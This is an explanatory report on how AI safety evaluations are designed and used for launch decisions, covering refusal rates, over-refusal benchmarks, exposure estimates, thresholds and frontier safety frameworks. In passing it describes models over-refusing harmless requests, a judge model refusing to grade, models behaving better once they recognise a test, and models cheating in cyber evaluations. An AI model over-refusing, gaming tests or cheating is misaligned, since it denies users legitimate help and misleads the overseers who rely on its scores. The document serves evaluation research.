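Evaluators measure a refusal rate by collecting prompts, recording the model's response to each, having a judge decide whether each response is a refusal, and averaging the verdicts. The choice of prompts can change which model looks safer. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five benchmarks into one safety score for each of 24 models. It also tested some models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, with and without added text designed to break the models' safeguards. GPT-4 Turbo scored better than GPT-4o mini on the plain requests (0.898 to 0.849) but worse when the text was added (0.602 to 0.765).

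The measured rate also depends on the judge. Kaiyom and colleagues used two language models as judges and averaged their scores. They had also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it graded only 72.8% of one model's HarmBench responses, mainly because it refused to grade harmful text. Dropping the ungraded responses would make the model look safer, because they would tend to be the most harmful.

Some evaluators use a simpler judge that compares the opening of each response with a list of stock refusals. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) uses such a judge, so a reply that began "I can't help with that" would count as a refusal whether it went on to describe a method of self-harm or to offer a helpline.

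The average refusal rate gives every failure the same weight, whether the model wrote a rude joke or explained how to take an overdose. It leaves out the quality of the answers the model does give and how often real users make such requests. It also leaves out how the model treats harmless requests, so a model that declines everything gets a perfect score.

### Over-refusal and partial answers

The usual way to expose such a model is to add harmless prompts that look dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. When developers train a model to reject a larger share of harmful requests, it may also start rejecting requests like this one.

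Some evaluators combine results on harmful and harmless prompts into an F1 score, but a model that refuses everything can score well, just as the program that always answered "unsafe" did on R-Judge. Separate refusal rates for each are easier to interpret. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares two earlier training methods, SafeChain and R2D. R2D made models refuse many harmful requests, but often many more harmless ones too. SafeChain reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection. The developers of a children's product and of a tool for security researchers might reasonably choose different methods.

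XSTest, a widely used over-refusal test, has 450 prompts that mix harmless requests with similar harmful ones. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page marks it as saturated across 81 models. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has 580 prompts and adds scenarios with several exchanges, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. Small differences on such tests still need careful interpretation. *Dialectics of Alignment* reports over-refusal rates of 1.33% and 1.86% for two models on 913 prompts, a difference of only five prompts.

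Refusing and complying are also no longer the only responses developers want. OpenAI describes training its models to give a partial or high-level answer when the full detail could be unsafe. A teenager who asks how many painkillers are dangerous might get a warning that overdoses can cause lasting damage, a question about whether they have taken any, and a number to call. A judge that recognises only refusals would count this as a failure, although it is much better than "I can't help with that". XSTest distinguishes full refusal, partial refusal and full compliance, but these grades don't show whether a partial answer was any good.

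Current tests of self-harm conversations tend to score whether a reply follows a detailed policy. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that a new version of GPT-5 complied with the company's desired behaviour in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who judged responses to sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so scoring quality introduces disagreement that counting refusals mostly avoids. That disagreement seems acceptable because it is about the quality of the reply, which is what matters to the user.

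OpenAI has also worked on recognising risks that become clear only over several messages, and checked that the change left everyday chats much as they were. This check serves the same purpose as an over-refusal test but doesn't require a definition of refusal.

### The HarmBench audit

Even if refusing harmful requests is the right behaviour, a single refusal score may combine several tendencies. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for a single tendency in HELM Safety's published results for 81 models. Four of the benchmark's five datasets could plausibly measure such a tendency, but three were saturated, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. One of the three, SimpleSafetyTests, contains blunt requests about self-harm and other subjects, much like the invented team's prompt set.

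HELM Safety's overall score is the mean of five benchmarks, but only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 0.67, still separated the models well enough to analyse. A model that drops ten points on HarmBench drops only two points overall if its other scores stay the same. Stanford CRFM, which created HELM, put the software into maintenance mode in June 2026, so the saturated benchmarks may well stay in the average.

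The audit used 398 HarmBench items. If one tendency explained the results, a statistical model with a single refusal ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each item should predict fairly well which items each AI model passes. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and measured the error in predicting them by log-loss, where lower is better. The best statistical model with one ability had a log-loss of 0.322. One with three separate abilities, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, had a log-loss of 0.258. Using seven abilities, one for each subject area, gave 0.255, hardly better than using three.

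The copyright items differed most from the rest. Whether a model reproduces a song's lyrics probably depends much more on whether it memorised them in training than on whether it recognises a dangerous request. Suppose one model fails all 100 copyright items, a quarter of the test, and passes the other 298. Another passes every copyright item but complies with 100 of the other harmful requests. Both score 74.9%, but a company worried about chemical weapons should not treat them as equally safe.

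The audit also compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. When Stewart and colleagues matched models on the single score, the two companies' models still differed on 13 items. Matching them separately for each of the three kinds of request reduced that number to one. Some apparent differences between developers may therefore come from averaging unlike items. But the auditors acknowledge that matching within each kind of request may also have hidden real differences between the companies. They also had only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models to compare.

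Other limits apply to the whole audit. The 81 models are a convenience sample, and models from the same developer often share training methods, so they are not independent cases. Two language models did the grading, and a pass required a perfect score from both. HarmBench's original grading method might have produced a different pattern. The audit also covers only one benchmark at one date. It shows that one ability is too few but doesn't establish how many there are. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but by a smaller margin (0.278 against 0.293).

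It is worth asking evaluators for scores by type of request. This takes them almost no extra work, because they already have the result for each item before averaging.

### Multiplying failures by how often people ask

Yu and colleagues' review of 210 benchmarks suggests that HarmBench's problems are common. They found that 170 benchmarks (81%) test only known risks with predetermined triggers, while two test for wholly unforeseen risks. 79% rely on pass or fail rates, and 68% test a single exchange. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. The reviewers assigned these categories by hand and ask readers to treat the counts as trends.

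For the decision about teenagers, relying on known risks is the least of these problems, because self-harm is a known risk. A test of known risks may be what the decision-maker needs, as long as she doesn't treat a good score as evidence about other risks. The missing information about severity and frequency affects her more directly.

Yu and colleagues propose a simple way to add frequency:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

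Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into a category. The prevalence figures come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. The table below applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, using the refusal rates in the paper's appendix.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Estimated frequency | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.000011 | 11 |
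| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.000069 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 0.0115 | 11,500 |

The last two rows of the paper's summary table contain an error. They list refusal rates of 0.806 for violence and 0.848 for sexual content, which would produce estimates of about 0.0015 and 0.009, but neither matches the printed results. The appendix reverses the two rates, and its results follow from the formula, so the rates were probably swapped in the summary table. The estimate for sexual content is much higher with either set of rates.

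The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by only four percentage points, but the estimated frequencies differ almost tenfold. An engineer deciding which category to work on would learn much more from the last column than from the refusal rates. Within one category, the formula can't change which model looks better, because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number.

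Converting refusal rates into estimates of exposure can change how models rank when the categories are added together. Claude 3 Opus had a higher overall refusal rate than Haiku (0.844 against 0.827) but refused fewer sexual requests. Adding the estimates for the four categories gives about 20,000 unrefused requests per million queries for Opus and 12,800 for Haiku.

Sexual content isn't a thousand times more important than self-harm just because its estimated exposure is a thousand times higher. An adult who asks for an erotic story and gets one may have suffered no harm, while one reply to a suicidal user could contribute to a death. The formula also counts every response that isn't a full refusal as a failure. AIR 2024, the benchmark behind these figures, has a middle grade for ambiguous responses, so some of the 11 self-harm cases could be partial answers of the kind developers now want.

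Yu and colleagues account for severity in an example about copyright. They multiply a failure rate of 0.6%, a prevalence of about 1%, a 0.2% chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit, 3.6 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591. This gives about $13,600 a year, which they round to $10,000. Several of the inputs are rough stand-ins. They estimate the chance of a lawsuit by dividing all American copyright suits by takedown notices, few of which necessarily involve a chatbot. The typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which understates the expected loss because a few awards are enormous. The estimate could help a company decide whether to consult a lawyer about copyright, but it is too rough to determine how much insurance to buy.

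### Hard tests and ordinary conversations

The formula works only if the test prompts in each category resemble what people ask. OpenAI's tests of sensitive conversations, like its tests for users under 18, concentrate on difficult cases. Multiplying the 9% failure rate on its self-harm test by the prevalence of self-harm conversations would therefore probably overstate the number of bad replies.

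For three kinds of conversation, OpenAI published enough figures to check whether the relative improvement on a hard test carries over to ordinary use.

| Kind of conversation | Failures on the hard test, before and after | Reduction on the hard test | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
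| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The reductions on the hard tests and in real traffic are close for self-harm, but the hard tests overstated the improvement for the other two. The self-harm comparison is also imperfect, because the reduction in real traffic includes the effect of other safeguards OpenAI introduced at the time. A team should therefore measure the failure rate on a random sample of ordinary conversations before multiplying it to estimate exposure, and keep the hard test for finding faults.

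### One dataset for two decisions

Yu and colleagues applied their recommendations to a problem much like the invented company's. They simulated American teenagers' conversations about mental health with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A language model graded the replies on a scale developed for therapists who treat young people. For each kind of problem, they estimated the number of monthly conversations by multiplying together the number of young people who use AI for mental-health advice, how often they do so, the share of teenagers each company reaches, and how common the problem is. They then multiplied this estimate by the severity of each scenario and by how far the replies fell short. They call the result potential-harm burden.

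For suicide attempts that result in injury, the burden for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that for Claude Sonnet 5, but Sol's burden per interaction was lower, so the higher total does not show that Sol is more dangerous. The last column below gives each model's burden divided by its monthly interactions.

| Model | Share of teenagers reached | Replies below "Good" | Monthly interactions | Total burden | Burden per interaction |
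|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 12.5% | 46,200 | 15,900 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 10% | 9.7% | 14,000 | 7,700 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 12.5% | 2,300 | 1,200 | 0.52 |

The paper doesn't define "monthly interactions". Its figures are most consistent if the column counts only conversations with replies below "Good" and Gemini's share is 23% instead of the printed 10%. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* gives 23% for Gemini in its account of the Pew Research Center survey that Yu and colleagues used. On this reading, the burden per conversation of any quality is about 0.043 for Sol, 0.053 for Gemini and 0.065 for Sonnet. Sol has the lowest figure on either reading.

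The gap in total burden therefore comes mainly from the number of teenagers who use ChatGPT. Its share among teenagers is almost 20 times Claude's, but its lower burden per conversation reduces the gap in total burden to about 14 times.

The total and the burden per conversation are useful for different decisions. A regulator with time to press only one company for improvements should look at the total, since the same small improvement would reach far more teenagers through ChatGPT than through Claude. A school choosing a chatbot for its pupils should look at the burden per conversation, because it will have the same number of pupils whichever product it picks, and the total would count against ChatGPT just for having more users.

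But the school shouldn't put much weight on a difference of this size. The grading model was compared with an expert on only 30 replies and agreed exactly on 77% of them, and repeating the test might well change the order.

The totals have two further problems, which largely cancel out in comparisons between models because they affect all three companies about equally. First, Yu and colleagues use an estimate that 5.4 million young people have sought mental-health advice from AI. The estimate comes from *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed young adults as well as adolescents, so it is probably too high for teenagers alone. Second, they assume that the share of conversations about a problem equals the share of teenagers who have it, although someone in crisis may talk to a chatbot much more or much less than other teenagers do.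 Both problems directly affect absolute figures, such as the estimate that 100,000 ChatGPT conversations a month about self-injury receive replies with too little empathy or understanding. Yu and colleagues present the results as illustrations of possible exposure, not as counts of harm.

### The invented developer's estimate

The hypothetical company expects 200,000 teenagers to use the model in a typical week if it opens access to all teenagers. To estimate exposure, the team also needs the share of those users who will disclose self-harm or suicidal thoughts and the share of those disclosures that the model will handle badly.

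For the first share, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate covers users of all ages and leaves out self-harm without suicidal intent, so the figure for teenagers could be considerably higher. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of American teenagers had got emotional support from chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* cites a 2023 government survey in which 20.4% of high-school students had considered attempting suicide. Neither figure can be converted into a weekly rate of disclosure, but both are reasons for caution. The team uses 0.15% as its low estimate and a guess of 1% as its high one.

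For the second share, the team compares the 2% that the refusal rate seems to imply with the 32% from the search for helplines and the clinician's reading. The team assumes one such conversation per affected teenager per week.

| Weekly estimate | Low (0.15%) | High (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who disclose | 300 | 2,000 |
| Inadequate conversations if 2% fail | 6 | 40 |
| Inadequate conversations if 32% fail | 96 | 640 |

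Using the clinician's judgement instead of the refusal rate multiplies the exposure estimate by 16, while using the high prevalence instead of the low one multiplies it by less than seven. The team was therefore right to check the replies before commissioning a study of prevalence. The 32% is a minimum, because nobody has yet checked the remaining conversations for dangerous content.

The team could try to measure prevalence in a pilot by running a classifier on the logs, but these conversations are so rare that false flags could outnumber correct ones. Suppose the true share is 0.15% and the classifier catches 90% of the teenagers who disclose, while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among 200,000 users, it would correctly flag 270 and wrongly flag 1,997. The team would then estimate the share at 1.1%, which is more than seven times the true figure and close to the team's high estimate.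 A clinician would have to read a sample of the flagged conversations to correct the figure, and a sample of the others to find out what the classifier missed.

The same arithmetic helps the head of product choose the size of the pilot. If clinicians spend 15 minutes on each flagged user, 2,267 flags take about 567 hours a week, which is full-time work for about 15 clinicians. A pilot with 20,000 teenagers would take about 57 hours a week, which two clinicians could manage. Both numbers help her judge whether she can keep a promise to parents that a person will check every worrying conversation, and she can't get either from a refusal rate.

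### Decisions that a refusal rate can inform

The hypothetical team can still use its refusal rate to catch regressions between versions, provided that the prompts, the judge and the settings stay the same. An engineer should investigate a sudden fall even if she doesn't know how often users make such requests. She should also investigate a sudden rise, because the model may have started refusing almost everything.

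Refusal rates can also help engineers tune a model or a filter, provided that harmful and harmless requests are measured separately. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) tests a method that adjusts how a model chooses its next word, without retraining it. On average over five datasets, the method cut refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% and raised refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%. An engineer can use these results to make a first choice between this method and the unmodified model, since the method reduces refusals of harmless requests and doesn't appear to weaken refusals of malicious ones.

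When a change improves one rate and worsens the other, exposure matters again. Suppose the invented team is setting a filter that blocks requests for methods of self-harm. A lenient setting blocks 95% of dangerous requests and 2% of harmless ones that use similar words, such as "this homework is killing me". A strict setting blocks 99% of the dangerous requests and 10% of the harmless ones. Going by the rates alone, the strict setting is four percentage points better on dangerous requests and eight points worse on harmless ones.

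If teenagers send 2,000 dangerous requests and 100,000 similar-sounding harmless ones each month, the strict setting stops 80 more dangerous requests and blocks 8,000 more harmless ones. The clinician might still prefer it, because giving a teenager a method of self-harm could do far more damage than wrongly blocking a complaint about homework. She would be less willing to choose it if many of the 8,000 requests came from teenagers trying to talk about a friend's death. In that case, the team could have the filter send doubtful messages to a version of the model that gives careful partial answers, so that a false alarm doesn't end the conversation.

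## Setting thresholds and checking that a result could change the choice

The head of product at the invented company still has to set her limit for inadequate conversations. She would open the model at 4% but not at 20%, so the limit lies somewhere between the two. She has already ruled out opening it with its current safeguards. Engineers are fixing the replies the clinician rejected and adding a session cap, and she has to choose between opening the repaired model with restrictions and delaying.

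### The parts of a decision rule

A decision rule needs a threshold, a margin for error, an action on each side of the threshold, and a named person who may override it.

The head of product has to choose the threshold herself, because it depends on how she weighs one harm against another, but she can give reasons for her choice. During a delay, many teenagers would go on using other chatbots. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, about 10% to 12.5% of replies from three leading models fell below "Good". The invented company's clinicians judge whole conversations on a different scale, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason to set the limit at 10%. If the rate were much higher, teenagers might be better off with the chatbots they already use. By the team's estimates of exposure, a rate of 10% would still mean 30 to 200 inadequate conversations a week. If she finds that intolerable, she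 should lower the limit now, before she sees a result.

The margin for error allows for luck in which conversations the team tested. Suppose clinicians read 200 new conversations and find 14 inadequate, or 7%. A 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 11%, so the true rate could be above the limit. If the head of product wants the whole interval to lie below 10%, no more than 11 of the 200 conversations (5.5%) can be inadequate. If the clinicians read 1,000, the maximum is about 80 (8%). Reading more conversations therefore lets the company set a more lenient pass mark without taking a bigger risk.

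She writes down three actions. If 11 or fewer conversations are inadequate, the company opens the model with restrictions. If 30 or more are inadequate, the whole interval is above 10% and the company delays. For any number in between, the clinicians read another 400 conversations, and the company opens the model only if the interval for all 600 is below the limit. She fixes the extra number in advance because a team that keeps reading until the total looks good will sometimes pass by luck. *Updates on AISI's work*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a tool for testing language models that avoids this problem by stopping when an estimate is precise or stable enough, regardless of the score.

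A rule should also specify a default for when people can't agree. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one for OpenAI's monitoring of its own models during training. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

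Somebody must be able to override the rule, because tests go wrong in ways nobody predicted. But it should be harder to override it to launch than to wait. At the invented company, the head of the safety team can delay a launch despite a passing result. The head of product can launch despite a failing result only if the chief executive signs a written explanation, which the company keeps with the result.

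### Uncertainty near the threshold

The right margin depends on what the team wants the score to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the similar questions evaluators might have asked.

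Researchers tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they account for the choice of questions. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The same thing can happen when a model is tested against a threshold. Suppose the invented team runs its repaired model five times on each of 200 test conversations, and clinicians find 7% of the 1,000 results inadequate. Suppose also that 30% of the variation comes from differences between runs of the same conversation, and the rest from differences between conversations. The 95% interval for those particular 200 conversations is 6.1% to 7.9%, well below the limit. The interval for all disclosures of the same kind is 3.9% to 10.1%, which extends above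 the limit, so the model fails.

Teenagers won't repeat the test conversations word for word, so the head of product needs the wider interval. If the clinicians instead read one run of each of 1,000 different conversations, that interval would shrink to between 5.4% and 8.6%. New conversations are therefore a better use of the clinicians' time than repeated runs.

Keller and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is, which can narrow the interval further but requires more assumptions. A team close to its limit has a reason to prefer whichever method gives the narrower interval, so the rule should specify the method before anyone has the data. No statistical interval accounts for differences between test conversations and real ones, or for an AI model that behaves better because it has recognised the test.

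### Ruling a danger in or out

A test result is strong evidence of danger if a safe model would be very unlikely to produce it, and strong evidence against danger if a dangerous model would be very unlikely to produce it. Few tests can provide both. A low score on an easy test is reassuring because a model that can't answer textbook questions about a subject probably can't guide someone through the hard parts. A high score on the same test is poor evidence of danger because many harmless models would get it too. Success on a very hard, realistic test is strong evidence of danger, but a model that fails might still be able to do serious damage in easier conditions.

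An easy test can therefore rule out a danger only while some models still fail it. Once the test is saturated, every new model gets a high score whether it is dangerous or not. The developer can then no longer use the test to argue that a model is safe, although a high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

Tests of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability range from a set it almost completely solved to a group it couldn't solve at all. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report from the AI security company Irregular, found that Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once, so that set can now offer little reassurance. On another set, which uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

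The failures on the Elite challenges offer some reassurance, but how much depends on the effort put into testing. The AI Security Institute has found that raising an AI agent's compute limit changes its measured capability, so a model that failed in testing might succeed if an attacker gave it more compute.

### Thresholds in three safety frameworks

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are generally clearer about the required safeguards than about which test results would trigger them.

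| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025; under revision since August 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| What triggers safeguards | A judgement that a model has crossed a capability threshold | A judgement that a model has reached "High" or "Critical", or that OpenAI can't rule this out | An alert set below the capability level, followed by a fuller assessment |
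| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, on advice from an internal safety group | No named person |

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a system rated "High" needs safeguards before deployment, while one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. A commentary published when this version came out, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a "Critical" rating and had given no details of the tests.

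In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity. In response, it tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. Eleven days after the announcement, a significant number of research tasks were still on hold. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring needed extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing being monitored.

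"Cannot rule out" is a good trigger for safeguards because the company doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous before acting. It also works when tests saturate, because a company that can no longer use a test to show that its model is safe has to add safeguards. If the rule required proof of danger, the company could use the saturated test as an excuse to do nothing. Somebody still has to judge when the evidence is good enough to rule out a danger, and OpenAI relied on expert assessments as well as test scores.

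Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists, for each capability threshold, the safeguards the company plans and the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. It doesn't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic dropped its prespecified tests in October 2024, partly because they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and partly because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The policy now calls for a strong argument from a developer that its models won't significantly raise the chance of catastrophe.

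Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes numbers but still requires judgement. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research staff at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if progress in AI capabilities doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. To tell whether the speed has doubled, someone has to estimate how fast progress would otherwise have been. Anthropic has revised its wording twice since February and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

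In February, Anthropic (2026) judged in its record of changes to the policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published the sabotage risk report that the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. That was a reasonable way to handle a threshold it could no longer measure with confidence.

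Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit margin for error. Its "alert thresholds" are meant to warn the company that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model triggers an alert, staff assess how close it is to that level and prepare a response. The company concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". In the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research centre GovAI welcomes the new lower thresholds for less severe harm, but criticises the framework for not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

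All three companies leave room for judgement, but without even the indicative results that Reed and colleagues asked for, outsiders can't tell whether a company applied its threshold or decided to launch first and justified the decision afterwards.

### A cyber-range result tied to a category

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers can safely let a model attack. No model completed The Last Ones, an early range from the AI Security Institute, until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and the institute planted no weaknesses in it for models to find.

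On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into the network without human help in every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, with the median time falling from 42.6 hours to 15.4 and the median cost from $429 to $168. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

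The institute said that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical". A model can reach that level either by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or by planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is good evidence of the ability to attack a hardened target. It is weaker evidence of the first ability, for which Irregular's tests on real software are more relevant. Astra's failure on the Elite challenges doesn't contradict the rating, because either ability is enough.

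However, Zero Energy is only one network. Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a success rate above 70% on that network, but repeating the attack can't show how the model would do on others. This is again the difference between benchmark and generalized accuracy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards. That was appropriate for rating what the models can do, but the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released product.

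The result probably couldn't have changed OpenAI's rating. The model's predecessor was already rated "Critical", and failure on one network would not have ruled out that rating for its successor. But the result was useful to other decision-makers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their defences. The institute also plans to test other companies' models, which could still do better or worse on Zero Energy than expected.

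### What a test is worth

The value of information is the reduction in expected loss from seeing a result before choosing. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the idea in their 1961 work on statistical decisions, and Ronald Howard developed it in a 1966 paper. To calculate it, a decision-maker works out the expected loss from her best choice now, and the expected loss if she waits for the result and makes the best choice after each possible outcome. The difference is the most she should pay for the test.

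The head of product can do this for her repaired model. Suppose, for illustration, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the safeguards are inadequate. Opening the model with inadequate safeguards would cause a loss of 100, in any unit, and delaying would cause a loss of 5. Her expected loss from opening it now is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is more than 5, so without a test she should delay.

Suppose the clinicians' test fails 90% of inadequate models and 20% of adequate ones. The chance of a fail is

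0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27.

If she delays after a fail and opens the model after a pass, delays add 0.27 × 5 = 1.35 to her expected loss. Opening inadequate models that passed adds another 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1. Her expected loss is therefore 2.35 instead of 5, so the test is worth 2.65. A perfect test would be worth 4.5, because she would delay only in the 10% of cases where she needed to. No test can be worth more than that, so she can refuse a more elaborate one offered for 6, whatever its details.

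This test is better at ruling out inadequate safeguards than at confirming them. A pass reduces the chance that the safeguards are inadequate from 10% to 1.4%, while a fail raises it only to 33%. She should still delay after a fail, because opening the model would then have an expected loss of 33.

Now suppose the only available test is saturated: it passes 95% of inadequate models and 99% of adequate ones. After a pass, the chance that the safeguards are inadequate is 0.095 ÷ 0.986, or 9.6%. Opening the model would have an expected loss of 9.6, so she should still delay. After a fail, the chance is 36%, so she should delay then too. The test never changes her choice, so it has no value for this decision, even though the company could truthfully announce that its model had passed.

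The 10% is the shakiest of these guesses. The table keeps everything else the same and varies it.

| Chance of inadequate safeguards | Best choice without a test | Value of the clinicians' test | Value of the saturated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Open | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | Open or delay | 3.33 | 0.19 |
| 10% | Delay | 2.65 | 0 |
| 40% | Delay | 0 | 0 |

The clinicians' test can change the head of product's choice only if her initial estimate of the risk is between about 1.2% and 30%. At 1%, she should open the model even if it fails the test, and at 40% she should delay even if it passes. The test is most valuable at 5%, where she has no reason to prefer either choice before seeing the result. If she thinks the risk is 10% and the clinician thinks it is 20%, they don't need to settle the disagreement, because both should want the test.

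The loss of 100 is also a guess, and people will disagree about how to compare a harmed teenager with a month's delay. The calculation can't settle that, and its decimals aren't meaningful. But we can use it to find tests that can't affect the choice, and to get someone who says a launch is "almost certainly safe" to admit that no result would stop her.

### Findings that arrive faster than repairs

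The calculation also assumes that the company will delay if the test fails. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove more generally that if repairs can't depend on what an evaluation finds, the evaluation has no value, however large or frequent it is. They also studied a company evaluating an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video.

From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, roughly one a fortnight. In that time, the company made only three changes that affected the live agent's behaviour. The share of interviews with a critical failure, such as lost data or sound badly out of step with the picture, peaked at 6.3% in May and fell to 2.5% by August. Zhang and Esposito think the company was probably limited more by its capacity to make repairs than by a lack of information about what to repair.

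They acknowledge that a company that deliberately saves up its changes and releases them together would leave the same record, and that some fortnightly findings may rightly have led to no change. Because every part of the service was evaluated, they also can't estimate how much the programme improved the agent. But the log of changes doesn't list an evaluation finding as the reason for any change, so an outsider could not connect findings to changes.

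Before the invented company pays for fortnightly tests after launch, it should check how quickly it can act on the results. If engineers need two months to retrain the model, the rule should also include a faster action, such as shortening the session cap or suspending teenagers' access.

The interview study also shows how a change of reviewers can affect whether scores cross a threshold. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall index. When the stricter one joined, raw scores looked flat although the agent was improving. A rule based on the raw average could have raised or missed an alarm because of who was scoring. Zhang and Esposito recommend having at least one reviewer score part of every batch and giving some of each batch to two reviewers, so that the company can adjust for differences in strictness.

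Results go out of date too. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without new evaluations, the company could no longer have told whether the agent had changed as much as it did after the largest update. The estimate is very imprecise (95% interval 1 to 21 weeks) and applies to one agent, so other companies shouldn't copy it. But a decision rule should give each result an expiry date.

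### When people aim at the metric

The obvious objection to tying a metric to a decision is that people will game it. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tended to break down once policymakers used them for control. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, similarly argued that the more a social statistic matters to decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it was supposed to monitor. For example, a school may drill pupils for an exam and neglect everything else.

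Both problems could easily arise at the invented company. Engineers might train the model to put a helpline number in every reply, which would raise the score from the team's simple search program without improving the rest of the reply. Clinicians who know that a 12th inadequate conversation will delay the launch might start rating doubtful replies as adequate. Cheating by the models themselves is a further difficulty. The AI Security Institute reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its tests of cyber capability.

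Making the metric harder to game is better than detaching it from the decision. Detaching it would remove the metric's main use and only some of this pressure, because companies would still have commercial reasons to improve any safety score they publish.

The team can write new test conversations for each launch and keep them from the engineers who repair the model. Clinicians can judge conversations without knowing the running total, and the team can mix in some that the clinicians judged months ago to see whether their standards have slipped. But new conversations make it harder to compare versions, and engineers will gradually learn what scores well even if they never see the test.

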